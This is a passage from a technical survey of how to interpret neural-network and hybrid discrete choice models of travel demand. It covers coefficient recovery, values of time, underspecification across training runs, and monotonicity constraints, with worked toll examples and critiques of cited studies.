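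Double machine learning still leaves the analyst some discretion. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) revisits a study by Dube and others of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online platform. X includes text describing each job, so a learned function is a natural choice. But equally reasonable learning methods gave values for the effect of pay that differed enough to change the economic conclusion.

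### Recovering coefficients from invented choices

Sifringer and colleagues tested their hybrid on choices between two options. The true utility of each option is

U = −1 × p + 0.5 × a + 0.5 × b + q × c + e

where p is the price, a, b, q and c are other variables, and e is a Gumbel draw. They generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 choices for training and 200 for testing, and fitted five models to each. One logit had the correct form. Another used all five variables but not the product q × c, a mistake a modeller could easily make. The L-MNL had p, a and b in its formula and gave q and c to a network with 25 hidden units. A second hybrid put all five variables in both the formula and the network. The fifth model was an ordinary network with no formula. It predicted 74% of the test choices correctly, but the table leaves it out because it has no coefficients to check. The first three columns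 give average errors.

| | Price coefficient | Coefficient of a | Ratio of the two | Test choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the correct form | 6.4% | 14.4% | 10.8% | 77% |
| Logit without the product | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% | 66% |
| L-MNL | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.3% | 76% |
| Hybrid with shared variables | 60% | 74% | 460% | 75% |

The L-MNL does almost as well as a model with the correct form. Even that model has errors, because 1,000 choices are a small sample. The hybrid with shared variables predicts almost as many choices correctly as the L-MNL, so an analyst who checked only its predictions would have little reason to doubt its coefficients.

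Most of the misspecified logit's error seems to come from scale. Leaving out q × c moves it into the unseen part of utility, which makes the noise larger and all the coefficients smaller. By the paper's formulas, the product has a variance of about 1.22 and the Gumbel draw about 1.64. Together they have a standard deviation 1.32 times that of the Gumbel draw alone, which should shrink every coefficient by about 24%. This is close to the average error of 26.7%, and the shared shrinkage explains why the model recovers the ratio of the coefficients much more accurately than the coefficients themselves.

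A model can predict the average response correctly even if its cost coefficient is too close to zero. Suppose a factor missing from the survey adds 1.5 to the car's utility for half of all commuters and subtracts 1.5 for the other half. With the true cost coefficient of −0.20, the 2-dollar toll would reduce the share of drivers from 45.5% to 39.5%. A logit model that leaves out the missing factor can match both figures exactly, but only with a cost coefficient of about −0.12, so it fails the recovery test by a wide margin. It would also be wrong about each half, predicting a fall of 6.0 percentage points for everyone when the true falls are 7.9 and 4.2 points, respectively.

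The main simulation is also an easy case for the L-MNL, because the price is unrelated to the network's variables. The team made it harder by replacing q with a mixture of q and the price:

q' = s × p + √(1 − s²) × q

With s up to 0.4, the L-MNL was practically as accurate as the logit with the correct form. With s up to 0.8, it was more accurate than logits with the wrong form. The paper calls s the correlation between the price p and q', but this is true only if p and q have the same variance. By the paper's formulas, the variance of q is more than five times that of p. Unless the team rescaled them, the actual correlations at s = 0.4 and s = 0.8 would be about 0.2 and 0.5, so 0.4 and 0.8 may be too high to treat as safe correlations.

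The coefficients also depend on the size of the network. With fewer than about ten hidden units, the network could not learn the product, and the coefficients stayed close to those of the misspecified logit. The coefficients were stable from 10 to 100 units, then moved away from their true values as larger networks began to fit noise.

In a harder test, the team took travellers' characteristics from a real Swiss survey and generated utilities with terms as extreme as the fifth power of income. The true coefficients were −1 for time and −2 for cost. The L-MNL estimated −1.01 and −1.99. A logit with simple linear terms estimated −0.65 and −1.63. Its form was wrong enough to distort even the ratio of the two coefficients, the value of time, which came out at 0.40 instead of 0.50.

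Bagheri and colleagues ran a similar test on their network, which adds random draws to utilities. It recovered the true coefficients from 10,000 invented choices among three options when they used independent Gumbel draws both to create the data and to fit the model. In all these tests, the invented travellers follow a formula that the successful model can represent, so the results show that training can find the right coefficients when the model has the right form, but not that real travellers follow that form.

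Researchers who study language models also use tests with a known answer. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and others released in 2023, turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether a method for finding circuits recovers the program. Because these weights look unlike those that training produces, Gupta and others published InterpBench, a collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits, in 2024.

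But Méloux and others found in 2025 that there may be more than one right answer. In small networks trained on logical functions, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could fit the same circuit. As with the shared price, more than one explanation can pass the usual tests.

### The value of time in the Swissmetro survey

The true values behind real choices are unknown, so a model's estimates can't be checked against them. In a March 1998 survey, Swiss travellers chose between driving, taking an ordinary train and taking the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic railway. Sifringer and colleagues fitted several models to 7,234 of these choices and tested them on another 1,802. The table gives each model's estimate of the value of time, in Swiss francs per minute. In the last column, a figure closer to zero means better predictions.

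| | Value of time | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with nine coefficients | 1.93 | −1433 |
| Logit with all the available variables | 1.25 | −1322 |
| Hybrid with shared variables | 1.28 | −1257 |
| L-MNL with nine coefficients | 1.13 | −1181 |
| L-MNL with coefficients for time, cost and frequency only | 1.06 | −1108 |

(The paper divides the cost coefficient by the time coefficient, which is the reverse of the usual value of time, so its own figures rise from 0.52 to 0.94.)

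The value of an hour therefore falls from about 116 francs to 64 when the specification changes. A planner deciding whether to build a faster railway could reach opposite conclusions from these two figures.

Sifringer and colleagues think the simple logit is biased because it fits poorly. They note that the ratios from two more advanced choice models without neural networks also moved towards the L-MNL's as fit improved. This is some evidence for the lower figure, but better predictions don't guarantee better coefficients. For example, the hybrid with shared variables predicts better than either logit, but its cost coefficient isn't identified.

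TasteNet adds to the doubt because, on the same survey, Han and colleagues found that it gave higher values of time on average than their benchmark logits, while L-MNL gave lower values than the logits in Sifringer's comparison. The two teams used different benchmarks, so the results may be compatible. Still, both hybrids did well on invented data, and we can't tell from that which value of time to use for Switzerland.

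Other coefficients changed too. Luggage made driving less attractive in the simple logit (a coefficient of −0.114) but more attractive in the L-MNL with the same nine coefficients (0.116). Both estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Adding a network also changed the estimate of the unseen part of utility. Sifringer and colleagues fitted nested logits that allowed cars and ordinary trains to share unseen qualities. Without a network, k in the nested logit formula from the red-bus example was 0.70, and a value below 1 means that the two options are related. It rose to 1 when the network received all the variables except time, cost and frequency. The hidden resemblance between cars and trains seems to have come from variables that the simple model left out or used badly.

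### What a recovered coefficient leaves open

Suppose an L-MNL has recovered the true cost coefficient, −0.20. It may still mispredict the toll's effect, because the price affects utility only through the formula, but the probability of driving also depends on the network. Imagine that the survey included few people over 60, and that the network wrongly subtracts 3 from the car's utility for them. The model then predicts that the toll would reduce their probability of driving from 3.6% to 2.4%. With the correct utilities, the probability falls from 42.6% to 33.2%, so the predicted drop is about one-eighth of the true one.

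The rule against sharing variables also has a drawback. If commuters resent paying more than 9 dollars, an ordinary network can learn this from trips above that price, but the network in an L-MNL can't because price isn't one of its inputs. The analyst would have to suspect the threshold in advance and write it into the formula by hand.

What-if questions about the network's own variables are a bigger problem. In the L-MNL with only time, cost and frequency in its formula, one of the network's inputs is who pays for the ticket. If a tax change led employers to stop paying, the network alone would determine the predicted effect, and it could predict something absurd without affecting β. This is Han and colleagues' main objection to the third definition.

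Adding the two parts also gives everyone the same cost coefficient. Suppose the true coefficient is −0.30 for poorer commuters and −0.10 for richer ones. Also suppose the two groups are equally large and the model estimates −0.20. The network receives each commuter's income, so it can adjust the car's utility until the model matches the current share of drivers in each group. The table shows what happens after the 2-dollar toll.

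| | Driving before the toll | True share after | L-MNL's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer commuters | 33.2% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Richer commuters | 52.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

The model fits present behaviour perfectly, and its coefficient is the true average. But it predicts that the toll would reduce driving by 8.2 percentage points among poorer commuters and 9.9 among richer ones, when the true figures are 11.8 and 5.0, so it is wrong about which group would respond more. For all commuters, it predicts a fall of 9.1 points, close to the true 8.4, so a planner who looked only at the total would not notice the error.

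A single coefficient may not recover the average taste either. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus simulated choices 1,000 times for travellers from the Swissmetro survey, with tastes that depended on things like age, income and who paid for the ticket. A logit with one coefficient each for cost, time and frequency produced averages too close to zero, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true averages. That logit had no network to adjust its constants, so an L-MNL might do better.

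They also tested the method of Farrell, Liang and Misra, in which a network supplies a different coefficient for each kind of traveller. When they split the data repeatedly and took the median result, the 95% intervals contained the true averages 94% to 95% of the time. But the intervals were very wide. The average standard error for the cost coefficient was 1.61, compared with 0.07 for a logit with the correct form. In about half of the runs, the results were consistent with cost having no effect. With 50,000 travellers, the estimates were almost as accurate as the correct logit's.

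TasteNet can also represent differences between richer and poorer commuters, because its taste coefficients can depend on income. But a "true value" is then a function of travellers' characteristics, so checking it requires comparing curves instead of a few numbers. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) adds that the coefficients of both hybrids describe relationships in the observed data, not how related attributes would adjust if someone deliberately changed one of them.

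The third definition also depends on which variables the analyst puts in the formula and which in the network. On the Swissmetro survey, the L-MNL predicted best with only time, cost and frequency in its formula. Sifringer and colleagues tried a similar split on a smaller Swiss survey with 1,376 usable responses, leaving only time, cost and distance in the formula, but the network fitted noise in the training data and the model predicted new choices poorly. With a full hand-written formula, the L-MNL predicted 79.2% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.7% for the logit alone. An analyst can use such tests to choose the split that predicts best, but the choice also decides which coefficients the definition covers. If the analyst moves luggage into the network, for example, the definition no longer covers its coefficient, even if a planner has a question about luggage.

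## Reading what-if answers from the fitted function

To answer a question about luggage, a planner can run the model with and without a suitcase and compare the probabilities, without needing the luggage coefficient. The same approach works for fares and travel times, even in a network with no hand-written part. This approach underlies what Han and colleagues consider the most popular view of interpretability, which requires only that people can compute quantities such as elasticities from a model.

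### Elasticities without coefficients

Wang and colleagues collected the formulas for doing this with a neural network. In the table, P is the probability the network gives to an option, and the slope of P in an attribute is the change in P per unit of that attribute.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Market share of an option | average of P over all people |
| Substitution between two options | P of the first / P of the second |
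| Elasticity with respect to cost | (slope of P in cost) × cost / P |
| Value of time | (slope of P in time) / (slope of P in cost) |

(The paper puts a minus sign in front of the last formula, which would give a negative value of time to anyone who dislikes both delays and costs.)

None of these formulas contains a weight. In a logit model, the slopes in cost and time are the cost and time coefficients, each multiplied by P × (1 − P). This factor cancels in the last formula, which leaves the usual ratio of coefficients.

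The three-unit toll network shows how this works without coefficients. After the toll, driving costs 10 dollars and the network gives a 26.894% probability of driving. Raising the cost by one cent lowers the probability to 26.796%, so the slope is about −9.8 percentage points per dollar and the elasticity is about −3.7. Making the drive a tenth of a minute longer lowers the probability by the same amount, so the commuter would pay 10 cents to save a minute. At the old price of 8 dollars, the same steps give 25 cents a minute.

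In a companion paper from 2018, Wang and colleagues measured a network's interpretability by the difference between its probability function and the true one. By this measure, networks beat a two-option logit in most of their simulations. The logit did better only with small samples and modellers who already knew everything about the choice. As with the recovery of true coefficients, an analyst can make this comparison only for simulated travellers.

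Han and colleagues' objection that the computed values may be absurd applies to logit models too. They cite a 2002 study of brand choice by Hruschka and others, in which a logit model sometimes gave elasticities with the wrong sign because its form was too simple. Han and colleagues call an answer credible if it agrees with prior knowledge, such as that a higher cost never attracts customers. They add that prior knowledge can change over time and differ between applications.

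### One design, a hundred networks

Wang and colleagues also tested how credible the computed quantities are. They used 8,418 responses from a July 2017 survey that asked 2,073 people in Singapore about seven hypothetical trips each. In these responses, people could choose between walking, public transport, ride hailing, driving and an autonomous vehicle. The networks had 25 inputs, including costs, travel times and income.

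The team first tried 100 random network designs and kept the one that predicted best, which had five hidden layers. They then trained this design 100 times on the same 5,050 choices, so the networks differed only because of randomness in training, such as the starting weights. On average, these networks predicted new choices 5 to 8 percentage points better than a logit with a plain weighted sum.

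To draw a demand curve from each network, the team varied the cost of driving and held every other input at its average. Three of the networks predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of new choices correctly, but their demand curves were very different. In the first, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from 7 to 9 dollars. In the third, it began to rise steeply once driving cost more than 25 dollars, a range with few observations. (The paper puts the steepest slope of the first curve at about 6.5 points per dollar and blames the difference on two ways of measuring slopes. But a fall of 88.8 points over two dollars requires a slope of at least 44 points per dollar somewhere.)

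The market shares were much better. The table gives averages over 100 networks, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

| | True share | Best design, trained 100 times | 100 random designs | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 9.5% | 9.0% (1.3) | 2.1% (3.6) | 4.8% |
| Public transport | 23.9% | 23.4% (2.1) | 12.6% (15.1) | 23.1% |
| Ride hailing | 10.8% | 10.2% (1.2) | 2.2% (4.1) | 1.3% |
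| Driving | 44.5% | 46.9% (1.8) | 80.4% (23.3) | 68.6% |
| Autonomous vehicle | 11.2% | 10.5% (1.3) | 2.8% (4.5) | 2.2% |

The logit's errors are surprisingly large. A logit with a constant for every option matches the shares in its training data exactly, so a 24-point error in the share of driving on similar data suggests that this logit is a poor benchmark. The error could also arise because the table counts only each person's most likely option. Either way, the networks trained with the best design were accurate and agreed with each other.

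Elasticities varied widely across the 100 networks. The elasticity of driving with respect to its own cost averaged −1.9, with a standard deviation of 5.0. If the values followed a bell curve, about 35% of them would be positive. Taken literally, a 10% rise in the cost of driving would reduce driving by 69% in a network one standard deviation below the average (−6.9) and increase it by 31% in a network one standard deviation above (+3.1). The elasticity of public transport with respect to its fare varied even more, averaging −4.3 with a standard deviation of 9.6.

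The value of time also varied widely across the networks, and some gave a negative value. Within one network, the median traveller in the test data would pay $27.80 to save an hour, but a sizeable share of travellers had negative values, which implies that they would pay to arrive later. Wang and colleagues consider the median plausible because other studies put the value of time between 21% and 254% of the hourly wage. At the average American wage, which they use for comparison, that range is $5.70 to about $70 an hour, so very different medians would also count as plausible.

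### Why good predictions leave the slopes free

The Singapore networks compute different functions, so they differ more seriously than networks whose hidden units are merely reordered. According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because the training problem has many solutions of similar quality, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts.

Training maximises a likelihood that depends on the network's probabilities at the observed prices and travel times, but not on its slopes. Where there are few observations, the curve can take almost any shape. If only 10 of the 1,684 test choices involved driving costs above 25 dollars, a network that got all 10 wrong would lose 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, less than the difference between the first and third networks above.

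A fitted curve can have the wrong slope even where there is plenty of data. In the toll example, the logit demand curve falls by about 4.9 percentage points per dollar at a cost of 8 dollars. A second curve could add a small wave that moves the probability up and down by one point and repeats every dollar. The two curves never differ by more than one point, so they predict almost equally well. But the wave's slope reaches 6.3 points per dollar, so near 8 dollars the second curve's probability of driving rises with cost over about a fifth of each dollar.

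The wavy curve would be almost perfectly interpretable by the 2018 measure, although its elasticity has the wrong sign at many prices. The value of time is even less reliable because it is the ratio of two slopes. It becomes enormous as the slope in cost approaches zero, and it changes sign when that slope does.

This also explains why the predicted market shares were so accurate. A market share is an average of probabilities, so it involves no slopes, and errors for different people can cancel. Wang and colleagues note a similar divide in the theory, where mathematicians can prove that a fitted function approaches the true one as data accumulate, but proving the same for its slopes is much harder.

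### Equally accurate models that disagree

The problem also arises outside travel. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that predict held-out data equally well. Which of these models it returns is more or less arbitrary, yet they may behave very differently under new conditions.

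Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters: the rate β at which infected people infect others, and the number of days D that they stay infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. These two epidemics look identical at first, but by the model's equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and less than 5% at the peak of the second.

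Both parameters have a clear meaning, and the model's form comes from theory. The form is also exactly right, because the team generated the data from the same model. So a model can satisfy the definitions based on parameter meaning and on theory and still be underspecified. The toll example has the same problem when the data stop at 9 dollars.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which relying on the wrong feature helps a model fit its training data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. A structural failure should appear every time the model is trained, whereas underspecified models differ from one run to the next. The team therefore retrains a model with different random numbers, confirms that the accuracy stays the same, and compares the resulting models on stress tests, which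 check behaviour that accuracy doesn't measure. Raising the price of driving and checking that demand falls is one such test.

One application used 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Many genetic markers are nearly interchangeable, so each model used a different selection. The models were about equally accurate for British people similar to those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for people of other backgrounds. A model's accuracy in the first group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

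Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained networks in groups of 100, and in each group they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the units that training temporarily switches off, or all three. Varying the starting weights often caused the largest differences in the networks' answers on individual cases. On tables of numbers, the kind of data that choice modellers use, it generally also caused the largest differences in how inputs ranked by importance, even between networks that gave the same answer. The team cautions that different rankings don't prove that the networks work differently inside.

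### What an average repairs and what it hides

Wang and colleagues recommend averaging over many runs. The average of their 100 demand curves reasonably falls fastest between about 5 and 20 dollars, and it rises only slightly at prices above 25 dollars. Averages also vary less as the number of runs grows. With a standard deviation of 5.0, the average elasticity over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.5, so another 100 runs would probably give an average close to −1.9 again.

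That standard error measures the uncertainty of the average, not how much the models agree. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, averaged effect curves over all models whose error was within 5% of the best model's, and drew an uncertainty band around each average. In 15 of the 29 datasets for which they report results, the band contained less than 70% of the best model's own curve. It contained less of that curve where a larger share of the models came close to the best, which they attribute to greater diversity among the models. But the uncertainty of an average shrinks as more models enter it, so part of this pattern probably comes from how they calculated the band. With only two models, the band usually contained the best model's whole curve.

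Averaging can also produce a response that no single network predicts. Suppose that in every run nearly all commuters stop driving within a two-dollar range, as in the first Singapore network, but that this range differs from run to run. The average curve then falls gently, as it would if some commuters switched early and others late, even though each run predicts that nearly all of them switch within two dollars of each other.

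A planner asking about one group has a similar problem. Suppose half the runs predict that a toll will reduce driving by 16 percentage points among poorer commuters and by 2 points among richer ones, while the other half predict the reverse. If the groups are equally large, every run predicts a fall of 9 points overall. The networks disagree about which group would respond more, but the average over runs is also 9 points for each group, which could mislead the planner into thinking that both would respond equally. An average therefore can't replace the disaggregated answers that Han and colleagues ask for.

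Averaging doesn't remove errors that most of the runs share. On average, the Singapore networks predict that people become less likely to take public transport as the cost of driving rises above 20 dollars, although driving and public transport should be substitutes. Similarly, they predict that a 1% rise in the price of ride hailing reduces walking by 2.4% on average. The standard error of that average is about 0.8, so random differences between runs probably don't explain the result.

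*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a 2023 alternative to averaging, which is to report that one input matters more than another only if that holds in every near-best model. Many claims in an averaged ranking fail this test. For a toll, a planner could report the direction of a group's response only if it is the same in all the runs, and otherwise say that the data don't settle the question.

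### The 2026 audit

Newer and more accurate networks still have these problems. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on a large collection of tables so that it needs little preparation for a new one. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (Yingshuo Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one called Mitra on the Swissmetro survey and on 10,000 trips from London travel records.

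For each choice in the test data, they raised the cost of one option by 1% of its observed range and checked whether its probability fell. They estimated the value of time from similar small changes. Their benchmark was a logit whose cost and time coefficients can only be negative, so it passes the first check automatically. The values of time for Mitra in the London rows are medians.

| | Logit | Mitra |
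|---|---|---|
| **Swissmetro** | | |
| Choices predicted correctly | 63.7% | 77.7% |
| Cases where demand fell as cost rose | 100% | 90.3% |
| Value of time (francs per hour) | 79.7 | 0.30 |
| **London** | | |
| Choices predicted correctly | 69.8% | 74.2% |
| Cases where demand fell as cost rose | 100% | 50.8% |
| Value of time, public transport (pounds per hour) | 1.76 | 7.47 |
| Value of time, driving (pounds per hour) | 18.3 | −5.7 |

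On Swissmetro, Mitra beat the logit by 14 percentage points and usually responded to cost in the right direction. But it implied that the typical traveller would pay only 0.30 francs to save an hour, while published estimates are between 50 and 100 francs. A planner relying on it would conclude that passengers place almost no value on a faster railway. So a model can pass a check on the direction of its responses and still get their relative sizes badly wrong.

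On the London data, Mitra's response to a higher cost was in the right direction about half the time. The check ignores the size of the response, so a tiny rise in demand counts as much as a large one. Some of the failures may therefore come from nearly flat curves rather than steeply rising ones, though a flat curve would be no more useful for setting a fare.

The London figures for public transport show that a median can mislead. Mitra's median is 7.47 pounds an hour, within the range of 5 to 20 that the audit cites as usual for London commuters, but 40% of its individual estimates for public transport were negative, as were 65% of those for driving. The logit's figure of 1.76 is below the usual range, although the team considers it reasonable for short urban trips. Someone who compared only the 7.47 and the 1.76 would therefore prefer Mitra without seeing its negative estimates.

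Yingshuo Wang's team suggests that Mitra fails to separate who chooses an option from why they choose it. If wealthier travellers take more expensive trips and also have strong preferences about how to travel, a network may learn that a high cost goes with a high probability of being chosen. In D'Amour's terms, that would be a structural failure, and averaging over runs would not remove it. The audit used only one training run per dataset, so it can't confirm this. It also left out TabPFN, the study's second foundation model, because testing its responses would have taken too much computation. As a repair, the team proposes adding the foundation model's predictions to a logit that alone determines the response to cost and time.

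### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian statistics offers a more systematic kind of averaging, which weights every possible set of parameters by how plausible it is given the data. Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, approximate this by adding random noise to each training step, so the weights keep moving among values that fit well. They save many sets of weights along the way. Each set gives an estimate of each traveller's value of time, and the spread of these estimates gives an interval.

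The first test used simulated choices, so that 95% intervals could be checked against the true trade-offs between attributes. An ordinary network's intervals contained the true values 81% of the time with 1,000 choices and 93% of the time with 10,000, so it can learn the right slopes given enough data. A logit is readable, but one that ignored the curves in the true utility function got worse with more data, falling from 75% to 62%, because its intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

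This simulation favoured the network, though, because the invented attributes varied independently and the data therefore included many combinations of high and low values. On real roads, longer trips usually cost more, which makes it harder to separate the effects of time and cost. Even a large dataset may not make the estimates stable. *DeepLogit* (Oon, Mepparambath and Feng, 2025) used smart-card records from a day with about 4.5 million public transport journeys in Singapore. It reports that stable, interpretable parameters are hard to get from this kind of data with existing hybrids such as L-MNL and TasteNet, perhaps because the networks' settings are difficult to choose.

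Villarraga and Daziano then used 3,277 real commuting trips in New York City, made by car, by public transport, or by walking or cycling. They compared an ordinary network with a structured model that adds networks to a hand-written utility formula. The two were almost equally accurate, at 78.71% and 78.15% respectively. But the ordinary network's median value of time was negative, even after averaging over the saved sets of weights, and some travellers' values were as extreme as $1,000 an hour. The structured model's values were positive for the whole sample.

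The same pair had found a similar contrast in *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), which used a network that links each traveller to others. When travellers could choose only between car and public transport, a general-purpose version gave a plausible median of $10.10 an hour, compared with $15.75 from a logit, but individual values ran from about −$70 to $80. Averaging over sets of weights made negative values less common and left the median almost unchanged, at $10.18. When walking and cycling were included, the medians were −$9.03 for car travel and −$2.61 for public transport, while the logit gave $12.64 for both.

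In the Bayesian study, Villarraga and Daziano tried several penalties on the size of the structured model's network parts. The values of time were positive under all of them, but the amounts varied, so the model did not settle how much an hour is worth. The choice of penalty also changed whether travellers appeared to value an hour saved more in a car or on public transport.

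## Building prior knowledge into the network

Some absurd answers remain after averaging over many networks. Han and colleagues prefer to rule them out in advance, and their own definition of interpretability reflects this. They call a model interpretable if it can be used to answer "what will happen if" and "but for" questions credibly at a disaggregated level. For example, before introducing a toll, a planner may ask what will happen if driving costs 2 dollars more. Afterwards, the planner may ask how many people would have driven but for the toll.

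The paper gives two examples of prior knowledge that a credible answer must respect: a cost elasticity that is never positive and "non-positive values of time". The second must be a slip for "non-negative", since the same section lists negative values of time among the faults of unconstrained networks.

The word "disaggregated" makes the definition much more demanding. In the general-purpose version of Villarraga and Daziano's network of linked travellers, the median effect of travel time on utility was −0.02, almost the same as the logit's −0.022. But the effect was positive for a significant proportion of individuals.

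### Transforms and penalties

TasteNet's network supplies the taste coefficients of a logit, which makes them easy to constrain. The network's raw output for a coefficient, β, can be any number, so Han's team put it through a formula such as −exp(−β) before using it in the logit. A raw output of 1.61 becomes −0.20, 0 becomes −1, and −1 becomes −2.72. The resulting coefficient is always negative, even for travellers unlike any in the survey.

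They also tried −ReLU(−β), which leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. A coefficient of zero also satisfies the rule, but it means the traveller ignores the attribute.

An ordinary network has no cost coefficient to transform, so analysts add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In *Deep neural networks for choice analysis: Enhancing behavioral regularity with gradient regularization*, Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) calculate how each option's probability changes with its own cost for every traveller in the training data. If the probability rises with cost, the penalty is the slope multiplied by a strength, λ, that the analyst chooses; otherwise there is no penalty.

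The penalties and transforms were tested on 10,000 trips from a Chicago travel survey. The table's figures for the neural models are averages over ten training runs. The last column also counts cases in which cost had practically no effect.

| | Choices predicted correctly | Demand fell as cost rose | Demand fell or stayed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.9% | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| Ordinary network with penalty | 73.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
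| TasteNet, no constraint | 71.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| TasteNet, ReLU transform | 71.2% | 42.6% | 100% |
| TasteNet, exponential transform | 71.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The penalty removed most of the wrong responses without reducing accuracy. TasteNet hardly needed a constraint here, probably because each traveller has a single cost coefficient for all prices, so the network can't learn a small bump in the demand curve. TasteNet also predicted no better than the plain logit.

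The ReLU transform never gave a response in the wrong direction, but it did harm by removing the effect of cost in more than half of the cases. A planner using that model would conclude that a toll would not change most of these travellers' choices. The exponential transform avoids this because its output never reaches zero, although it can come very close.

Han and colleagues object that a penalty can't enforce a constraint on unseen data, and even with the penalty, 1% of the responses in the Chicago test data were not clearly in the right direction. This weakness matters most at prices outside the observed range, which is where a new toll usually falls. Feng's team sorted trips by driving cost, trained networks on the cheapest 80% and tested them on the rest. The penalty raised the share of correct responses by about 65 percentage points in networks that had done badly without it.

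*Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models* (2023) extends the idea by generating extra inputs, called pseudo data, and penalising violations on those too. An analyst could then include trips at prices nobody has paid yet.

A penalty doesn't guarantee that the fitted model will obey the constraint, so the analyst has to check. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* uses a sign penalty and then reports the direction of 22 responses to travel times, fares and similar attributes, all as expected. But it reports only one result per attribute, which doesn't show whether the model is credible for individual travellers.

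Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, tried a different penalty on a related problem, predicting the number of ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of Chicago districts. They fit a straight line to the network's predictions as an input rises, then penalise the network wherever its predictions rise more slowly than the line. This also penalises a curve that always rises but gradually flattens, and they acknowledge that the straight line may introduce bias when the true relationship is curved.

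The penalty reduced the squared error in 19 of 20 combinations of network and input, by up to 36%, but the average absolute error rose in eight of them. These figures use the best of five penalty strengths for each combination, and the results vary erratically with the strength, so some of the gains are probably luck. In one case, a strength of 0.2 reduced the squared error by 15% and a strength of 0.4 raised it by 45%.

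### Networks that can respond in only one direction

An analyst can also build the network so that a higher price can move the output only in the right direction. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes the oldest method, which Archer and Wang published in 1993. In this method, every weight between the price and the output has a fixed sign, and every hidden unit applies a function that never decreases.

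The simplest version can't learn every curve that only rises or only falls. Common activation functions such as ReLU bend only upwards, and so does any sum of them with positive weights. If the network's output is the burden of paying to drive, it can learn that commuters resent each dollar above 9 more than the dollars below, but not that the first few dollars matter most. A 2023 design by Runje and Shankaranarayana removes this limit without adding any trainable weights.

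Some choice modellers instead use lattice networks, which store utilities in a look-up table. *Multiple Discrete-Continuous Choice Models with Flexible and Partially Monotonic Utility Functions* (Lee, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network rescales every input to run from 0 to 1. The table holds a utility for each combination of the inputs' extreme values, and the network interpolates between these utilities.

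For example, suppose driving has a utility of −2 when it is cheap and fast, −4 when it is cheap and slow, −4 when it is expensive and fast, and −5 when it is expensive and slow. For a trip with a rescaled cost of 0.3 and a rescaled time of 0.7, these four entries have weights of 21%, 49%, 9% and 21%, which gives a utility of −3.79.

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves that a table like this is monotonic in an input if and only if every pair of neighbouring entries along that input changes in the same direction. Here, utility falls with cost at every speed because −4 is below −2 and −5 is below −4. A table with ten inputs would require 5,120 such comparisons if it had to be monotonic in all of them.

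Kim and Bansal (2024), in *A new flexible and partially monotonic discrete choice model*, built a choice model from lattices and tested it on the choices of simulated travellers. A deep network predicted the choices marginally better, but the lattice model estimated much more accurately how much travellers would pay for an improvement. This suggests that constraining the direction of an effect can also improve estimates of its size, at least when the simulated travellers obey the constraint.

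None of these designs has a single cost coefficient. To get a value of time, an analyst has to divide two slopes for each traveller, as with an ordinary network. If the design constrains both time and cost, the ratio can't be negative, but it can still be far too large or too small.

The loss of accuracy varies a lot. In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, Yingshuo Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a network that could respond to cost in only one direction. On the Swissmetro survey it predicted 63.1% of choices correctly, almost the same as the logit's 63.6%. On London travel records it predicted 52.6% correctly, compared with 70.8%.

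That 18-point gap probably comes from the particular network, because another constrained model did well on the same London records. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) adds up a separate curve for each input and, during training, rules out any change that would give a curve the wrong slope. Without constraints, the model's prediction error (measured by cross-entropy) was 0.6734. Requiring that higher costs, longer times, more transfers and more congestion never make an option more attractive raised the error to 0.6792, and also specifying which way each curve should bend lowered it to 0.6757. A logistic regression had an error of 0.731, so the model with the full set of constraints lost only about 4% of the unconstrained model's advantage over logistic regression.

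Salvadé and Hillel also point out that a network with constrained utilities can still make absurd predictions. Suppose an extra dollar of driving cost lowers the car's utility by 0.2, as it should, but also lowers the train's utility by 0.3. The 2-dollar toll then reduces the car's utility to −3.5 and the train's to −3.4. The probability of driving rises from 42.6% to 47.5%, even though every utility changes in the permitted direction. They avoid this by letting each attribute affect only its own option's utility.

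### TasteNet on the Swissmetro survey

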